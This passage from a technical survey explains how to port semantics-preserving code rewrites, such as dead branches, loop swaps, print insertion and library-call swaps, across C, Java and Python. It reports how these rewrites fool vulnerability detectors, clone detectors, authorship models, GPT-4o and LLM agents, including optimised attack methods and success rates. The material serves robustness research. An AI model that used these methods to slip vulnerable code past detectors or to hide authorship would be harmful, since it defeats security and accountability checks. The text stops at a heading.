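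#### Jumps with `goto`

A C program can use `goto` to leave several loops at once. In Java, a labelled `break` does the same job. Python has neither, so the programmer needs a flag, an exception or a separate function.

C also allows a jump into the middle of a loop. *CF-GKAT* (2024), a formal method for validating control-flow transformations, has to account for this because a program that enters at a label inside the body may then repeat the whole loop. A rule that copies the body, for example to split `if (p || q)` into two branches, would also copy any label in it, and C does not allow the same label twice in a function. The simplest precondition is that the C code contains no labels. Java and Python ports can drop the `goto` check, although a Java port still has to follow labelled `break` and `continue` statements.

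#### Python's loop `else`

Python lets a loop have an `else` block, which runs when the loop ends without a `break`:

```python
for x in xs:
    if x < 0:
        break
else:
    print("no negatives")
```

C and Java have no equivalent of the `else` block on a Python `for` loop, so a rule ported from either language will not handle it. The `while` version with a separate counter can keep the block unchanged, because a `while` loop can also have an `else`. The `iter` and `next` version cannot, because it uses `break` to stop at the end of the list, so the `else` block would never run. For Python, a tester can add a rule that replaces the `else` with a flag. The program sets `found = False` before the loop and `found = True` before each `break` that leaves the original loop, then tests `not found` afterwards.

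### Which rewrites affect vulnerability detectors

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, tested four structural rules separately on C and C++ code. They started with 23,144 functions and applied each rule at one place at a time, which produced 48,182 new versions. They then compared how well vulnerability detectors performed on the original and transformed functions.

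Negating a condition and swapping its branches had the largest effect, lowering performance by an average of 15.8%. Splitting a compound condition into separate branches had the smallest, at 1.3%. Li and colleagues describe the effects of reversing a comparison, such as `a < b` to `b > a`, and of exchanging `for` and `while` as moderate. They suggest that negation lowers performance more because it moves whole blocks of code, which can put unrelated lines between a variable's assignment and its use. They did not test that explanation separately.

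Rath and colleagues found a similar pattern in C and C++ with a different measure. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions that a detector caught at first but missed after a rule changed one place in the code.

| Rule | Devign | ReVeal | ReGVD | UniXcoder | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the condition | 16.56% | 49.15% | 29.91% | 8.19% | 1.62% |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | 1.88% | 46.63% | 4.96% | 2.70% | 0% |
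| `for` to `while` | 17.45% | 37.29% | 6.48% | 0% | 0% |
| `while` to `for` | 11.11% | 35.80% | 2.33% | 0% | 1.64% |
| Expand `+=` and similar operators | 3.18% | 41.67% | 5.71% | 5.41% | 0% |

Negation ranks first for three of the five detectors and a close second for the other two. Devign (a model that shares its name with a dataset), ReVeal and ReGVD all process code as a graph. LineVul processes it as text, and these edits hardly affect it. However, Rath and colleagues tested the three graph models on the Devign dataset and the other two on Big-Vul, so the data may explain part of the gap.

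These results make branch negation a good rule to port early, especially since it needs only new syntax in Java and Python. They do not establish that it will be equally effective there, and the evidence from Java concerns other tasks. Rabin and colleagues tested three models that predict Java method names and found all of them sensitive to a set of six rules that included the loop exchange. In their experiments, a model that used data and control dependencies was more robust than models that used only the syntax tree, so a graph is not a weakness in every setting.

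Xu and colleagues tested clone detectors in both Java and C, with all 51 rules combined. On Java contest programs, CodeBERT's F1 score, which falls with both missed clones and false alarms, dropped from 94.06% to 19.89%. On C programs, the score of a detector based on the Mamba architecture dropped from 98.49% to 35.27%. The combination includes renaming and inserted code, so changes to loops and branches account for only part of these drops.

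Newer language-model agents, which work through a task in several steps, are also sensitive to code structure. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Structural rewrites lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 38.0% relative to the original code, but four of the transformations tested raised the success rate of at least one combination.

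## Inserting code that has no effect

An insertion rule needs only a gap between two statements, so it fits almost any function, whereas a loop rule needs a loop to rewrite. The attacker also chooses the names and strings in the inserted code. *DIP* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) builds a black-box attack on models such as CodeBERT around dead-code insertion.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used three insertion rules: a dead branch, a print statement and a try/catch wrapper. The table also includes unused variables, which are common in C rule sets. The name `t` and the string "set" stand for the ingredients.

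| Inserted code | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead branch | `if (0) { int t = 0; }` | `if (false) { int t = 0; }` | `if False: t = 0` |
| Unused variable | `int t = 0;` | `int t = 0;` | `t = 0` |
| Print statement | `puts("set");` | `System.out.println("set");` | `print("set")` |
| Wrapper | `do { ... } while (0);` | `try { ... } catch (Exception t) { throw t; }` | `try: ... except Exception as t: raise t` |

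Ramakrishnan and colleagues specify only the print statement for Python, so the other Python entries are direct translations of the Java forms. C has no exceptions, so its entry in the last row only imitates the structure of the wrapper.

### Dead branches in Java

The Java compiler rejects any statement it considers unreachable. Oracle's *Chapter 14. Blocks, Statements, and Patterns* defines reachability mainly by the structure of the code. For example, nothing can follow a `return` in the same block:

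```java
int add(int a, int b) {
    return a + b;
    int t = 0;       // error: unreachable statement
}
```

Java does not compile if a statement directly follows a `return`, because the statement is unreachable, but C and Python allow it. A rule that appends a statement to the end of a function therefore works in C and Python but fails on every Java method that ends with `return`. A Java port can insert the statement at the start of the method instead.

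Java also rejects `while (false) { x = 3; }`, because the loop body can never run. It makes an exception for `if (false) { x = 3; }`, and the usual dead-branch rule works in Java only because of this exception. Oracle explains that the exception lets programmers write `if (DEBUG)` and switch the constant `DEBUG` on or off without changing other code.

A loop can serve as dead code if its condition is not a constant expression. The Java compiler accepts `int n = 5; while (n > 7) k = 2;` because it ignores the value of an ordinary variable. Declaring `n` as `final` makes the condition constant, and the loop no longer compiles.

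Adding an `else` can cause another error:

```java
int same(int x) {
    if (false) { int t = 0; } else { return x; }
}
```

This method always returns `x`, but the compiler reports a missing return statement because it treats both branches as possible, and the branch that declares `t` does not return. A tool should therefore insert a separate `if` and leave the original code outside it.

Java's rules on definite assignment also affect dead branches. Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment* requires a local variable to have a value on every path that leads to a read. In this example, `n` is a parameter:

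```java
int k;
if (false) { System.out.println(k); }   // compiles
if (n > 7) { System.out.println(k); }   // error: k may have no value
```

The constant `false` gets special treatment because a branch guarded by it can never run, so replacing `false` with a less obvious condition may break a rule that used to compile.

Assignments in a dead branch can also cause errors elsewhere. If a method declares `final int k;`, inserting `if (false) { k = 1; }` makes a later `k = 2;` illegal. A lambda can read a local variable only if the program never reassigns it, and an assignment in a dead branch counts as a reassignment. The simplest precondition is that the inserted branch assigns only to variables it declares.

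### Dead branches in Python

Python accepts statements after `return` and inside `while False`. Although these statements never run, they can change the meaning of code that does run.

#### An assignment that hides a global variable

This function reads a global variable:

```python
limit = 10

def room(used):
    return limit - used
```

`room(3)` returns 7. Suppose a tool adds a dead branch that assigns to `limit`:

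```python
limit = 10

def room(used):
    if False:
        limit = 0
    return limit - used
```

Now `room(3)` raises an `UnboundLocalError`. The assignment makes `limit` local throughout the function, even though it is in a branch that cannot run, just as renaming `k` to `len` makes `len` local. The `return` line therefore refers to the local `limit`, which never received a value, instead of the global `limit`, which is 10.

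In C, `if (0) { limit = 0; }` has no such effect, and the function still returns 7. The same is true in Java if `limit` is an ordinary field.

Other statements can make a name local. Inserting `if False: import json` into a function breaks it if the function uses a `json` module imported at the top of the file. A `for` loop, a `with ... as` statement or a nested function definition in the dead branch can do the same. A dead `global` statement turns a local variable into a global one.

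#### A `yield` that stops the function from running

The following function adds up a list:

```python
def total(a):
    s = 0
    for x in a:
        s += x
    return s
```

`total([3, -1, 4])` returns 6. Here is the same function with a dead `yield`:

```python
def total(a):
    if False:
        yield 0
    s = 0
    for x in a:
        s += x
    return s
```

The call now returns a generator, an object that produces values one at a time on demand. Python makes any function that contains `yield` a generator function, even if the `yield` can never run. Calling `total` does not start the addition, and `total([3, -1, 4]) + 1` raises a `TypeError`.

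Looping over the generator does run the body, but it produces no values because the only `yield` is in the dead branch, so `list(total([3, -1, 4]))` is an empty list. The sum, 6, is attached to the exception that signals the end of the generator, which ordinary code doesn't read.

#### Preventing both errors

These errors are most likely when a tool copies code from another function. Copying a block from the same function is safer, because any name the block assigns to already has the right scope, and if the block contains a `yield`, the function was already a generator.

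If the inserted code comes from elsewhere, the tool can give each variable assigned in it a new name that does not occur in the function, and reject blocks that contain `yield`, `global` or `nonlocal`. It can also compile the original and changed functions without running them. The `symtable` module shows whether an original name has changed scope, and a flag on the compiled function shows whether it has become a generator.

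### Dead branches in C

`if (0)` is a safe guard in C, but a model could learn to ignore anything behind it. Some testers may prefer a condition that looks as if it could be true:

```c
if (n + 1 < n) { int t = 0; }
```

The condition is false for every integer except the largest, which is 2147483647 for a 32-bit `int`. Adding 1 to that value overflows, which is undefined behaviour in C, so an optimising compiler may delete the branch. Without optimisation, the sum often wraps around to a negative number and the branch runs, so a test on an optimised build can miss the problem. Even if the branch is harmless, the inserted condition adds undefined behaviour to a program that may have had none.

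The same condition is well defined in Java, but it is true when `n` is 2147483647, so the supposedly dead branch runs. In Python, the condition is false for every integer.

Code inside `if (0)` in C or `if (false)` in Java must still compile, so it cannot use an undeclared variable. Python accepts dead code that calls a function that does not exist, so a snippet that works as dead code in Python may need extra declarations in C and Java.

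### Unused variables

Adding an unused variable has no effect only if computing its initial value has no effect. `int t = 0;` is safe, but `int t = next();` may advance a counter or read input, and `t = a[0]` can fail if the array is empty. Number and string literals avoid these problems.

The C rule that declares a character array, such as `char t[] = "...";`, can become `String t = "...";` in Java and `t = "..."` in Python. The string needs new escaping for each language. A C string that contains `\u` followed by ordinary letters can stop a Java file from compiling, because Java processes Unicode escapes before it recognises strings.

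An inserted variable, like a renamed one, can hide a global variable in C or a field in Java. Putting the declaration in its own braces limits the variable's scope, but Python has no equivalent. Python also lets a function return all its local variables through `locals()`, so even a variable with a name used nowhere else can change the result.

#### Where C allows a declaration

Before the C23 standard, a label could not come directly before a declaration:

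```c
done:
    int t = 0;
    return s;
```

Many C compilers reject a declaration directly after a label or warn about it. They treat a declaration after `case 1:` in a `switch` the same way. Writing `done: ;` avoids the problem by adding an empty statement after the label. Java allows a declaration after `case 1:` but not after an ordinary label.

The C89 standard requires declarations to come before other statements in a block, and some projects still compile with a warning that enforces this. Inserting a declaration at the start of a block satisfies the rule.

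C++ also forbids a `goto` or `switch` from jumping past the declaration of an initialised variable into its scope. C allows this for an ordinary `int`, so the difference matters in datasets that mix C and C++.

Many C projects compile with `-Wall -Werror`, which reports unused variables and treats the warnings as errors. Inserting an unused variable `t` is legal C, but it stops these projects from building. Adding `(void)t;` usually silences the warning, but it means inserting more text. A tester who compiles functions separately, with different settings, won't see this failure.

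### Print statements

An attacker can insert a chosen word into a program as a string in a print statement. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this transformation on Java and Python and wrote that printing an arbitrary string does not change a program's semantics "in any way". Ramakrishnan and colleagues also count printing as semantics-preserving.

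That is true if the tester looks only at the function's return value, but the program's output changes. If a contest program should print `6` and the edited version prints `set` and then `6`, an automatic judge will mark the edited version wrong. The two programs are also not equivalent under the definition Zhang and colleagues used for MHM, which requires the same output for every legal input.

A strict tester should exclude print statements that run. Putting the statement in a dead branch gives the model nearly the same text without changing the output:

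```java
if (false) { System.out.println("set"); }
```

Testing both forms would also show whether the extra `if` changes the model's answer.

In C and Python, a print statement inserted after a function's final `return` compiles but never runs, so the output stays the same. In Java, it does not compile. At the start of the function, the print statement runs in all three languages. The same rule therefore produces both safe and unsafe edits in Python if a tool chooses between the start and the end at random.

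In C, a string passed directly to `printf` also needs a check for percent signs, because `printf` treats them as the start of a formatting instruction. For example, `printf("%s")` tries to read an argument that is not there. `puts` avoids this by printing the string as it is, followed by a new line.

### Try/catch wrappers

Java can put the whole body of a method inside a `try` block:

```java
int parse(String s) {
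    try {
        return Integer.parseInt(s);
    } catch (Exception t) {
        throw t;
    }
}
```

If `s` is "7", the method returns 7. If `s` is "x", `parseInt` throws an exception, and the wrapper catches and rethrows it. In both cases, the caller gets the same result as without the wrapper.

A wrapper that returns 0 in the `catch` block would turn the failure on "x" into a normal result, so a strict tester should exclude the wrapper. Testing only valid numbers would not reveal the change. An empty `catch` block has the same problem in methods that then return a default value.

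Definite assignment exposes some of these mistakes:

```java
int k;
try { k = Integer.parseInt(s); } catch (Exception t) { }
return k;    // error: k may have no value
```

Replacing the empty `catch` block with `throw t;` makes this code compile, because the program then reaches `return k;` only after a successful assignment. But if the original code declares `int k = 0;`, the version with the empty block also compiles, and it silently returns 0 when the assignment fails.

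Assigning a `final` variable in both the `try` and the `catch` block also causes an error. *Try/Catch DU Exception* (Cobbs, 2024) proposes relaxing this rule when the `try` block ends with the assignment.

#### Checked exceptions

According to Oracle, Java code will not compile if a method can throw a checked exception that it neither catches nor declares. If a wrapper replaces `throw t;` with `throw new Exception(t);`, the method needs a `throws Exception` declaration, and its callers may need changes too.

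Since Java 7, the compiler has worked out which checked exceptions `throw t;` can pass on, provided the `catch` block does not reassign `t`. The wrapper around `parseInt` therefore needs no `throws` declaration, which older versions of Java would require.

In Java, `catch (IOException t)` does not compile if nothing in the `try` block can throw an `IOException`, because the handler is unreachable. `catch (Exception t)` avoids this error, so it can be inserted into more methods.

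In Java, `catch (Exception e)` does not catch everything. According to Oracle's *Chapter 11. Exceptions*, Java keeps `Error` separate from `Exception` so that programs can catch recoverable problems without catching serious ones. For example, running out of stack space in a deep recursion throws an `Error` in Java, while Python raises a `RecursionError`, which `except Exception` does catch. This difference matters only if the wrapper hides the exception instead of throwing it again.

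Constructors need an exception to the whole-body rule. Java does not allow a call to `super(...)` inside a `try` block, so the tool must leave that call outside.

#### The exception's name in Python

The name in `except Exception as t` is a local variable, so a wrapper can fall into the same trap as a dead branch:

```python
from math import e

def grow(x):
    try:
        return e ** x
    except Exception as e:
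        raise e
```

`grow(0)` returns 1.0 without the wrapper, but with it every call raises an `UnboundLocalError` because the `except` line makes `e` local. The tool can choose a name that the function does not use, or write `except Exception: raise`, which needs no name.

#### What C can use instead

The closest C equivalent is `setjmp`, which marks a place in the program that a later call to `longjmp` can return to. It does not catch ordinary crashes, such as those caused by reading through a null pointer, and most C functions never use it. A `do { ... } while (0)` block is easier to add because it runs its contents once.

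Even this can change the program if the tool wraps only part of a loop:

```c
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
    do {
        if (a[i] < 0) break;
        s += a[i];
    } while (0);
}
```

For the array 3, -1, 4, the original loop stops at -1 and gives a sum of 3. In the wrapped version, `break` leaves only the inner block, so the program then adds 4 and gives 7. Wrapping the whole function body avoids this. When comparing languages, a tester should leave out the wrapper rule or report it separately, because `do` and `while` give a model quite different information from `try` and `catch`.

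#### Line numbers

Adding lines can change a program's error messages even if a wrapper rethrows every exception. Java stack traces and Python tracebacks usually include line numbers, as does the message from C's `assert`. A tester who counts error messages as behaviour can exclude programs that print them. Otherwise, the tester can reasonably compare error types and ignore line numbers, as long as the policy is the same for all three languages.

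### How much insertion affects models

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested each rule separately on Java models that predict a method's name from its body. They measured how well the words in the predicted name matched those in the real one, using the F1 score. For their seq2seq model, which reads code as a sequence of tokens, dead code lowered the score by 7.7 points and the try/catch wrapper lowered it by 9.4.

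The wrapper changes more of the text than a dead branch does, which may explain its larger effect, but the two figures alone are not enough to confirm that. Inserted text can also push some of the original code past a model's input limit. These models are much older than current large language models, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how a new model would perform.

The attacker's choice of location also matters. Srikant and colleagues describe an edited program as

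P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

where P is the original sequence of tokens, with empty slots for possible insertions. The vector z contains a 1 at each place to change and a 0 everywhere else, and u contains the new tokens. The attacker may change at most k places.

One of their examples is a short Python function called `foo`:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The five places to change are the two variable names and three positions where a print statement could go. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the model's prediction from "foo" to "delete".

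Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the rules and locations at random, then searched for the best tokens to insert. Srikant and colleagues also optimised the locations, which raised the attack success rate on Java and Python programs to about 1.5 times that of the earlier method. A port should therefore allow insertion at similar positions in each language. If the Java version can insert only at the start of a method while the C version can insert anywhere, a lower success rate in Java may just result from having fewer positions to choose from.

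Results for newer models often combine insertion with other edits. Sun and colleagues, for example, count a function as a success against GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini if any of five kinds of edit worked, so their success rates do not show the effect of dead branches alone. Measuring that effect for a current model requires running each insertion rule separately and treating live and dead print statements as different rules.

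## Changing types, data and library calls

C and Java attach a type to each variable, so a rule can change the type in a declaration, for example from `int` to `long`. Python attaches types to values, so an ordinary variable has no declared type to change. Rules for literals, comparisons and library calls can still apply in Python, but most need different preconditions.

### Moving an expression into a temporary variable

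In `total = price * (n + 1)`, a tool can compute `n + 1` first and store it in a new variable `t`.

| Language | New line |
|---|---|
| C | `int t = n + 1;` |
| Java | `int t = n + 1;` or, since Java 10, `var t = n + 1;` |
| Python | `t = n + 1` |

In C, a wrong type for `t` can change a comparison as well as cut off bits. Suppose `a` is an array of three integers:

```c
if (-1 < sizeof a) puts("yes");

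int t = sizeof a;
if (-1 < t) puts("yes");
```

The first test fails because `sizeof` gives an unsigned number, so C converts -1 to a very large unsigned number before comparing. The second test compares -1 with 12 and prints "yes". The C23 standard lets `auto` infer the type, but code that must compile under an older standard cannot use it.

Java's `var` takes its type from the initial value, which avoids this mistake. It does not work with `null`, a lambda or a bare list of array elements, because none of these has a type of its own.

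The new variable needs no declared type in Python, but where it is assigned matters in all three languages. If a program checks `i < n` before it reads `a[i]`, storing `a[i]` before the check means the read can go out of bounds. Storing a loop's condition before the loop keeps the condition at its first value.

### Constants that must stay constant

CODA's rule for constants replaces a literal with a variable that holds the same value. This is harmless in `x + 10`, but C requires a constant in some places:

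```c
int size = 3, one = 1;
int a[size] = {3, -1, 4};         // error
switch (k) { case one: s = 0; }   // error
```

Without the initial values, `int a[size];` creates a variable-length array. Many C compilers accept this inside a function, but none accept it for a global variable. Declaring `size` and `one` as `const` makes both lines valid in C++, but they are still not constants under the C standard. `enum { size = 3, one = 1 };` works in both languages.

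Java lets a variable set the length of an array, but it rejects `case one:` if `one` is an ordinary variable. It also accepts `byte b = 5;` but not `int t = 5; byte b = t;`. Another Java case compiles and gives a different answer:

```java
String s = "ab";
System.out.println(s == "a" + "b");   // true

String t = "a";
System.out.println(s == t + "b");     // false
```

The compiler joins the two literals in advance and reuses the string object it already has for "ab". With the variable `t`, the program joins the strings at run time and creates a new object. Declaring the new variable as `final` fixes all three Java cases.

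Python code rarely requires a constant, but a tool can still cause problems by putting the new assignment in the wrong place. If it inserts `t = 10` above a function's docstring, the docstring is no longer the first statement, so the function loses its documentation.

### Widening `int` to `long`

Quiring and colleagues included a C++ rule that changes each integer type to the next larger one. In C, changing the declaration alone is not enough:

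```c
int n;
scanf("%d", &n);
printf("%d\n", n);
```

If `n` becomes a `long`, both format strings must change to `%ld`, or the behaviour is undefined. On 64-bit Linux, a `long` is twice the size of an `int`, so `scanf` with the old format will usually fill half of `n` and leave the other half unset. `printf` may then read only the correct half and print the right number, so an output test can pass even though `n` holds the wrong value. On 64-bit Windows, the two types are the same size, so the mistake may have no visible effect.

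C++ output streams choose the format from the variable's type, so they handle this change correctly. But changing a `char` to a `short` alters the output. If `c` holds the letter a, `cout << c` prints `a` for a `char` but `97` for a `short`.

In Java, `%d` accepts both `int` and `long`. The compiler catches many other problems, since a `long` cannot serve as an array index or go into an `int` without a cast. It does not catch this one:

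```java
List<Integer> xs = new ArrayList<>(List.of(5, 6, 7));
int k = 1;
xs.remove(k);    // leaves [5, 7]
```

With `long k = 1;`, the code compiles but leaves the list unchanged. No version of `remove` takes a `long` position, so Java picks the version that looks for an equal object, and a `Long` never equals an `Integer`. For the same reason, `get(k)` on a map with `Integer` keys returns `null`. Code that relies on overflow, such as many hash functions, also gives a different result when the type is widened.

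Python has one built-in integer type with no fixed size, so a port drops the rule. The exception is numerical code that uses the NumPy library, whose arrays have types such as `int32` and `int64`.

### Rewriting literals

Three literal rules from C rule sets look trivial to port:

| Rewrite | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10` to `0xA` | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| `true` to `1` | Safe | Does not compile | Equal, but not identical |
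| `'a'` to `97` | Safe | Safe only in some places | Needs `chr(97)` |

Rewriting a decimal literal in hexadecimal is safe up to 2147483647, the largest 32-bit `int`. Above that, the rewrite can change a program's result. In C, `-1 < 2147483648` is true but `-1 < 0x80000000` is false, because C gives the hexadecimal literal an unsigned type. In Java, `0x80000000` is a negative number.

Java does not convert between Boolean values and integers, so it rejects both `boolean ok = 1;` and `if (1)`. A Java port could declare `ok` as an `int` and change every test to `ok != 0`, but replacing `true` with `!false` is simpler. The reverse rule, from `int` to `bool`, can change a value even in C, because storing 2 in a `bool` gives 1. Quiring and colleagues apply it only where the program uses the integer purely as a Boolean.

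In Python, changing `ok = True` to `ok = 1` has no effect on `if ok:`, and `ok == True` remains true. However, `print(ok)` prints `1`, `ok is True` is false, and converting the value to JSON gives `1` instead of `true`. A unit test that compares return values with `==` would not detect these differences.

The character rule, which replaces `'a'` with `97`, is safe in C because `'a'` already has type `int`. In Java, `char c = 97;` is legal, but making the replacement in a `println` call prints the number instead of the letter. Adding zero to a `char` in the call has the same effect. Python has no character type, so `'a'` is a string of length one.

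Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, used all three rewrites to attack authorship models. They had GPT-4o apply the rules, submitted each rewritten program to LeetCode, which tests solutions to programming problems, and then used a parser to check that the intended change had been made. LeetCode would reject a Java program containing `boolean ok = 1;`. This filtering keeps broken programs out of the results, but a tester should also count the rejections in each language. Otherwise, a rule that almost never works in Java will look as usable there as in C++.

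### Strings and equality

The same operator can compare the text of two strings or check whether they are one object in memory:

| Comparison | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | `strcmp(s, t) == 0` | `s.equals(t)` | `s == t` |
| Same object | `s == t` | `s == t` | `s is t` |

A port that copies `s == t` from Python to Java therefore changes its meaning.

A C program can point to a string, as in `char *s = "cat";`, or store it in an array, as in `char s[] = "cat";`. Changing the pointer to an array changes `sizeof s` from the size of a pointer to 4, for the three letters and the zero that ends the string. A function can safely return the pointer, but not a local array, because the array stops existing when the function ends.

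Quiring and colleagues have a C++ rule that replaces a `string` object with a character array. The array has a fixed size, 1,000 characters in their example, and they acknowledge that the replacement is not strictly equivalent. A 1,000-letter word would leave no room for the terminating null character. Comparisons also need rewriting, because `==` compares the text of `string` objects but the addresses of arrays.

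In Java, replacing `s.equals("yes")` with `s == "yes"` may work when `s` comes from a literal and fail when it comes from the keyboard. Replacing it with `"yes".equals(s)` is better because it changes the behavior only when `s` is `null`, in which case the original throws an exception and the new call returns false.

In Python, `s is "yes"` may be true or false when `s` equals `"yes"`, depending on whether Python has reused the string object, and recent versions warn about the expression. Changing `x == None` to `x is None` is a more useful rule, but it can't be used if the class of `x` defines its own `==`, as NumPy's array class does.

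### Library calls in C and C++

Quiring and colleagues' nine rules for library calls come from five transformers, four of which work in both directions.

| Transformer | Example | Available in C? |
|---|---|---|
| Input calls | `scanf` and `cin` | No |
| Output calls | `printf` and `cout` | No |
| Stream synchronisation | Add or remove `sync_with_stdio(false)` | No |
| Input source | Keyboard and file | Yes, through `freopen` |
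| Output destination | Screen and file | Yes, through `freopen` |

The two C rules may not preserve behaviour under a strict definition, since a program that writes to a file leaves the screen blank. For safe C substitutions, a tester can make smaller changes, such as replacing `puts(s)` with `printf("%s\n", s)` or `fgetc(stdin)` with `getchar()`. The first is safe only if the program ignores the call's return value.

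Replacing `cout` with `printf` takes more than a change of name:

```cpp
cout << fixed << setprecision(2) << x << "\n";
printf("%.2f\n", x);
```

The tool needs the type of `x` to choose between formats such as `%f` and `%d`. It also needs the current precision, which the program may have set many lines earlier. Quiring and colleagues find that setting by tracing the program's control flow.

By default, C++ keeps `printf` and `cout` output in order. Calling `sync_with_stdio(false)` makes the C++ streams faster but removes that guarantee. If one rule turns synchronisation off and another changes one of two `cout` statements to `printf`, the lines may appear in the wrong order, even though each rule is safe separately.

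### Building the Java and Python counterparts

Java programs often read lines with `Scanner` or `BufferedReader`:

```java
Scanner in = new Scanner(System.in);
String s = in.nextLine();
```

```java
BufferedReader in = new BufferedReader(new InputStreamReader(System.in));
String s = in.readLine();
```

Python offers a similar choice:

```python
s = input()
s = sys.stdin.readline()
```

Both swaps change more than the name of the call:

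| What changes | Java, `nextLine` to `readLine` | Python, `input` to `readline` |
|---|---|---|
| Checked exceptions | The method must catch or declare `IOException` | Python has none |
| Trailing newline | Both calls remove it | `input` removes it, `readline` keeps it |
| End of file | An exception becomes `null` | An `EOFError` becomes an empty string |
| Buffering | Both read ahead, by different amounts | Only `input` first sends any waiting output |
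| Imports | `java.util.Scanner` gives way to classes from `java.io` | The file needs `import sys` |

In Java, a tool that replaces `Scanner` with `BufferedReader` should change every read in the program, because if the two share the same input, one can consume lines that the other should read. Replacing a call that reads a number takes more work than replacing one that reads a whole line. `nextInt()` skips spaces and line breaks, so two calls can read `3 4`, but `Integer.parseInt(in.readLine())` fails on that line, so the tool has to add code that splits the line first.

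In Python, `int(s)` ignores the extra newline, but it makes `s == "yes"` false. Adding `.rstrip("\n")` removes the newline. The tool must check for the end of the file first, because otherwise a blank line and the end of the file both give an empty string, and a loop that waits for `EOFError` would never stop.

The buffering difference can also make a Python program hang when it prints a question for another program and then waits for the reply. `input()` sends the question before it waits, but `readline()` may leave it in the buffer, so each program waits for the other. The rewritten program needs to call `sys.stdout.flush()` before `readline()`.

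Like other rules that add imports, these swaps normally need whole files. A Java tool can avoid the import by using the full name, `java.io.BufferedReader`, though few programmers write it that way.

### Library choice as a sign of authorship

All the authors in Quiring and colleagues' dataset solved the same eight problems, so a program's task is little help in identifying who wrote it. Most contest programs read input and print a result, and an author who prefers `printf` may use it in every solution. This habit leaves traces in the included header, the name of the call and the format string.

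Quiring and colleagues report that a few changes, such as added `include` lines, were often enough to hide the code's author from one of the two models they attacked. Dipongkor and colleagues found a similar dependence in another model, PbNN, which is built on code2vec. When they measured which parts of the code influenced its output, preprocessor lines and comments stood out.

#### The attack by Quiring and colleagues

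The 2019 attack uses Monte-Carlo tree search to find a sequence of rules. It tries short random sequences, submits each result to the model, and uses the scores to decide which rule to apply next. The dataset held 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors. The attack targeted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and an LSTM.

| Measure | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original code | 90.4% | 88.4% |
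| Success in hiding the author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Success in imitating a chosen author, with two sample files | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Success in imitating a chosen author, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

Most of the successful hiding attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Every rewritten program gave the same output as the original on the contest's test file. Quiring and colleagues note that some of the library functions swapped for one another behave differently in rare cases, such as when memory runs out.

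Rules that copied names, headers and type aliases accounted for 38% of the transformations in successful imitations against the random forest and 48% against the LSTM, more than the library rules did. These shares are based on how often the attack used each family of rules, so they do not show how much its success would fall without the library rules.

#### The RoPGen attacks

In the RoPGen attacks from 2022, Li and colleagues imitate an author by comparing a program's style with samples of that author's code and changing the attributes that differ. They do not search by querying the model, and the imitation took 1.5 seconds per C++ program, compared with 2,417 seconds for the tree search. To hide an author, they imitate whichever other author seems most likely to cause a wrong answer.

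Li and colleagues tested PbNN and DL-CAIS, a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens. They then retrained both with the RoPGen defence, which adds imitated programs to the training data and trains smaller parts of the network on altered code. The table shows how often attempts to hide an author succeeded before and after the defence.

| Dataset | DL-CAIS | PbNN |
|---|---|---|
| C++ contest programs | 94.8% to 15.0% | 95.0% to 35.0% |
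| C from GitHub | 75.0% to 12.4% | 42.7% to 11.6% |
| Java contest programs | 66.3% to 10.9% | 60.3% to 25.0% |
| Java from GitHub | 45.0% to 4.2% | 64.5% to 25.7% |

The defence had a cost for PbNN, whose accuracy on unmodified C++ contest programs fell from 84.8% to 67.6%.

Before the defence, hiding the author worked better on C++ contest programs than on Java ones, perhaps partly because the Java attack had no rule for swapping library calls. But the Java dataset also had fewer authors (74 instead of 204) and more files for each (at least 30 instead of eight), so the models had more examples from each author to learn from. Even without library rules, the Java attack had the highest success rate for imitating a chosen author, 74.6%, with PbNN on code from GitHub.

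#### Later models

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, tested whether large language models resist these older attacks. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of C++ programs, altered one program in each pair, and asked whether the same person had written both. They conclude that the models have stronger baseline resilience than earlier authorship models.

The detailed results give that conclusion little support. With ordinary prompts, the models failed to recognise 44 to 88 of every 100 same-author pairs. Overall accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and much of that accuracy came from answering "different authors" most of the time. Warning GPT-4o that the code might be disguised raised its best accuracy to 70%, but the model still missed 41 of the 100 same-author pairs.

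Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models to identify who wrote a program, then attacked them with 28 kinds of rewrite. The attack succeeded 42.18% of the time against PbNN, an older model included for comparison. All the language models were more robust than PbNN except Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly fine-tune. The most effective rewrites removed comments or unused code, added print statements, or changed functions and control flow. The researchers attribute this to the number of tokens these rewrites change, which would also help explain why replacing a program's input and output calls can work well.

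Their experiment did not test that directly, because none of the 28 rewrites replaces one library with another. LeetCode would also be poorly suited to such a test, since its solutions normally receive input as function arguments and return the answer. The LeetCode collection is 62% C++, 25% Java and 7% Python, so its combined results mostly describe C++. To measure how much library choice reveals in Java or Python, a tester would need complete programs that read input and print output themselves, such as the Google Code Jam files.

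## Checking that behaviour is unchanged

Published transformation rules for C often change the behaviour of C code. From their catalogue of 94 rules, Hort and colleagues took the 39 that they could run on Devign's C and C++ functions, and read up to 20 rewritten functions for each. They rejected a rule if even one rewritten function behaved differently from the original, and 23 of the 39 failed. This result counts the rules that can go wrong but doesn't measure what share of the rewritten functions were wrong. None of the 16 rules that passed came from NatGen, one of the four rule sets tested.

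### Why the rules failed

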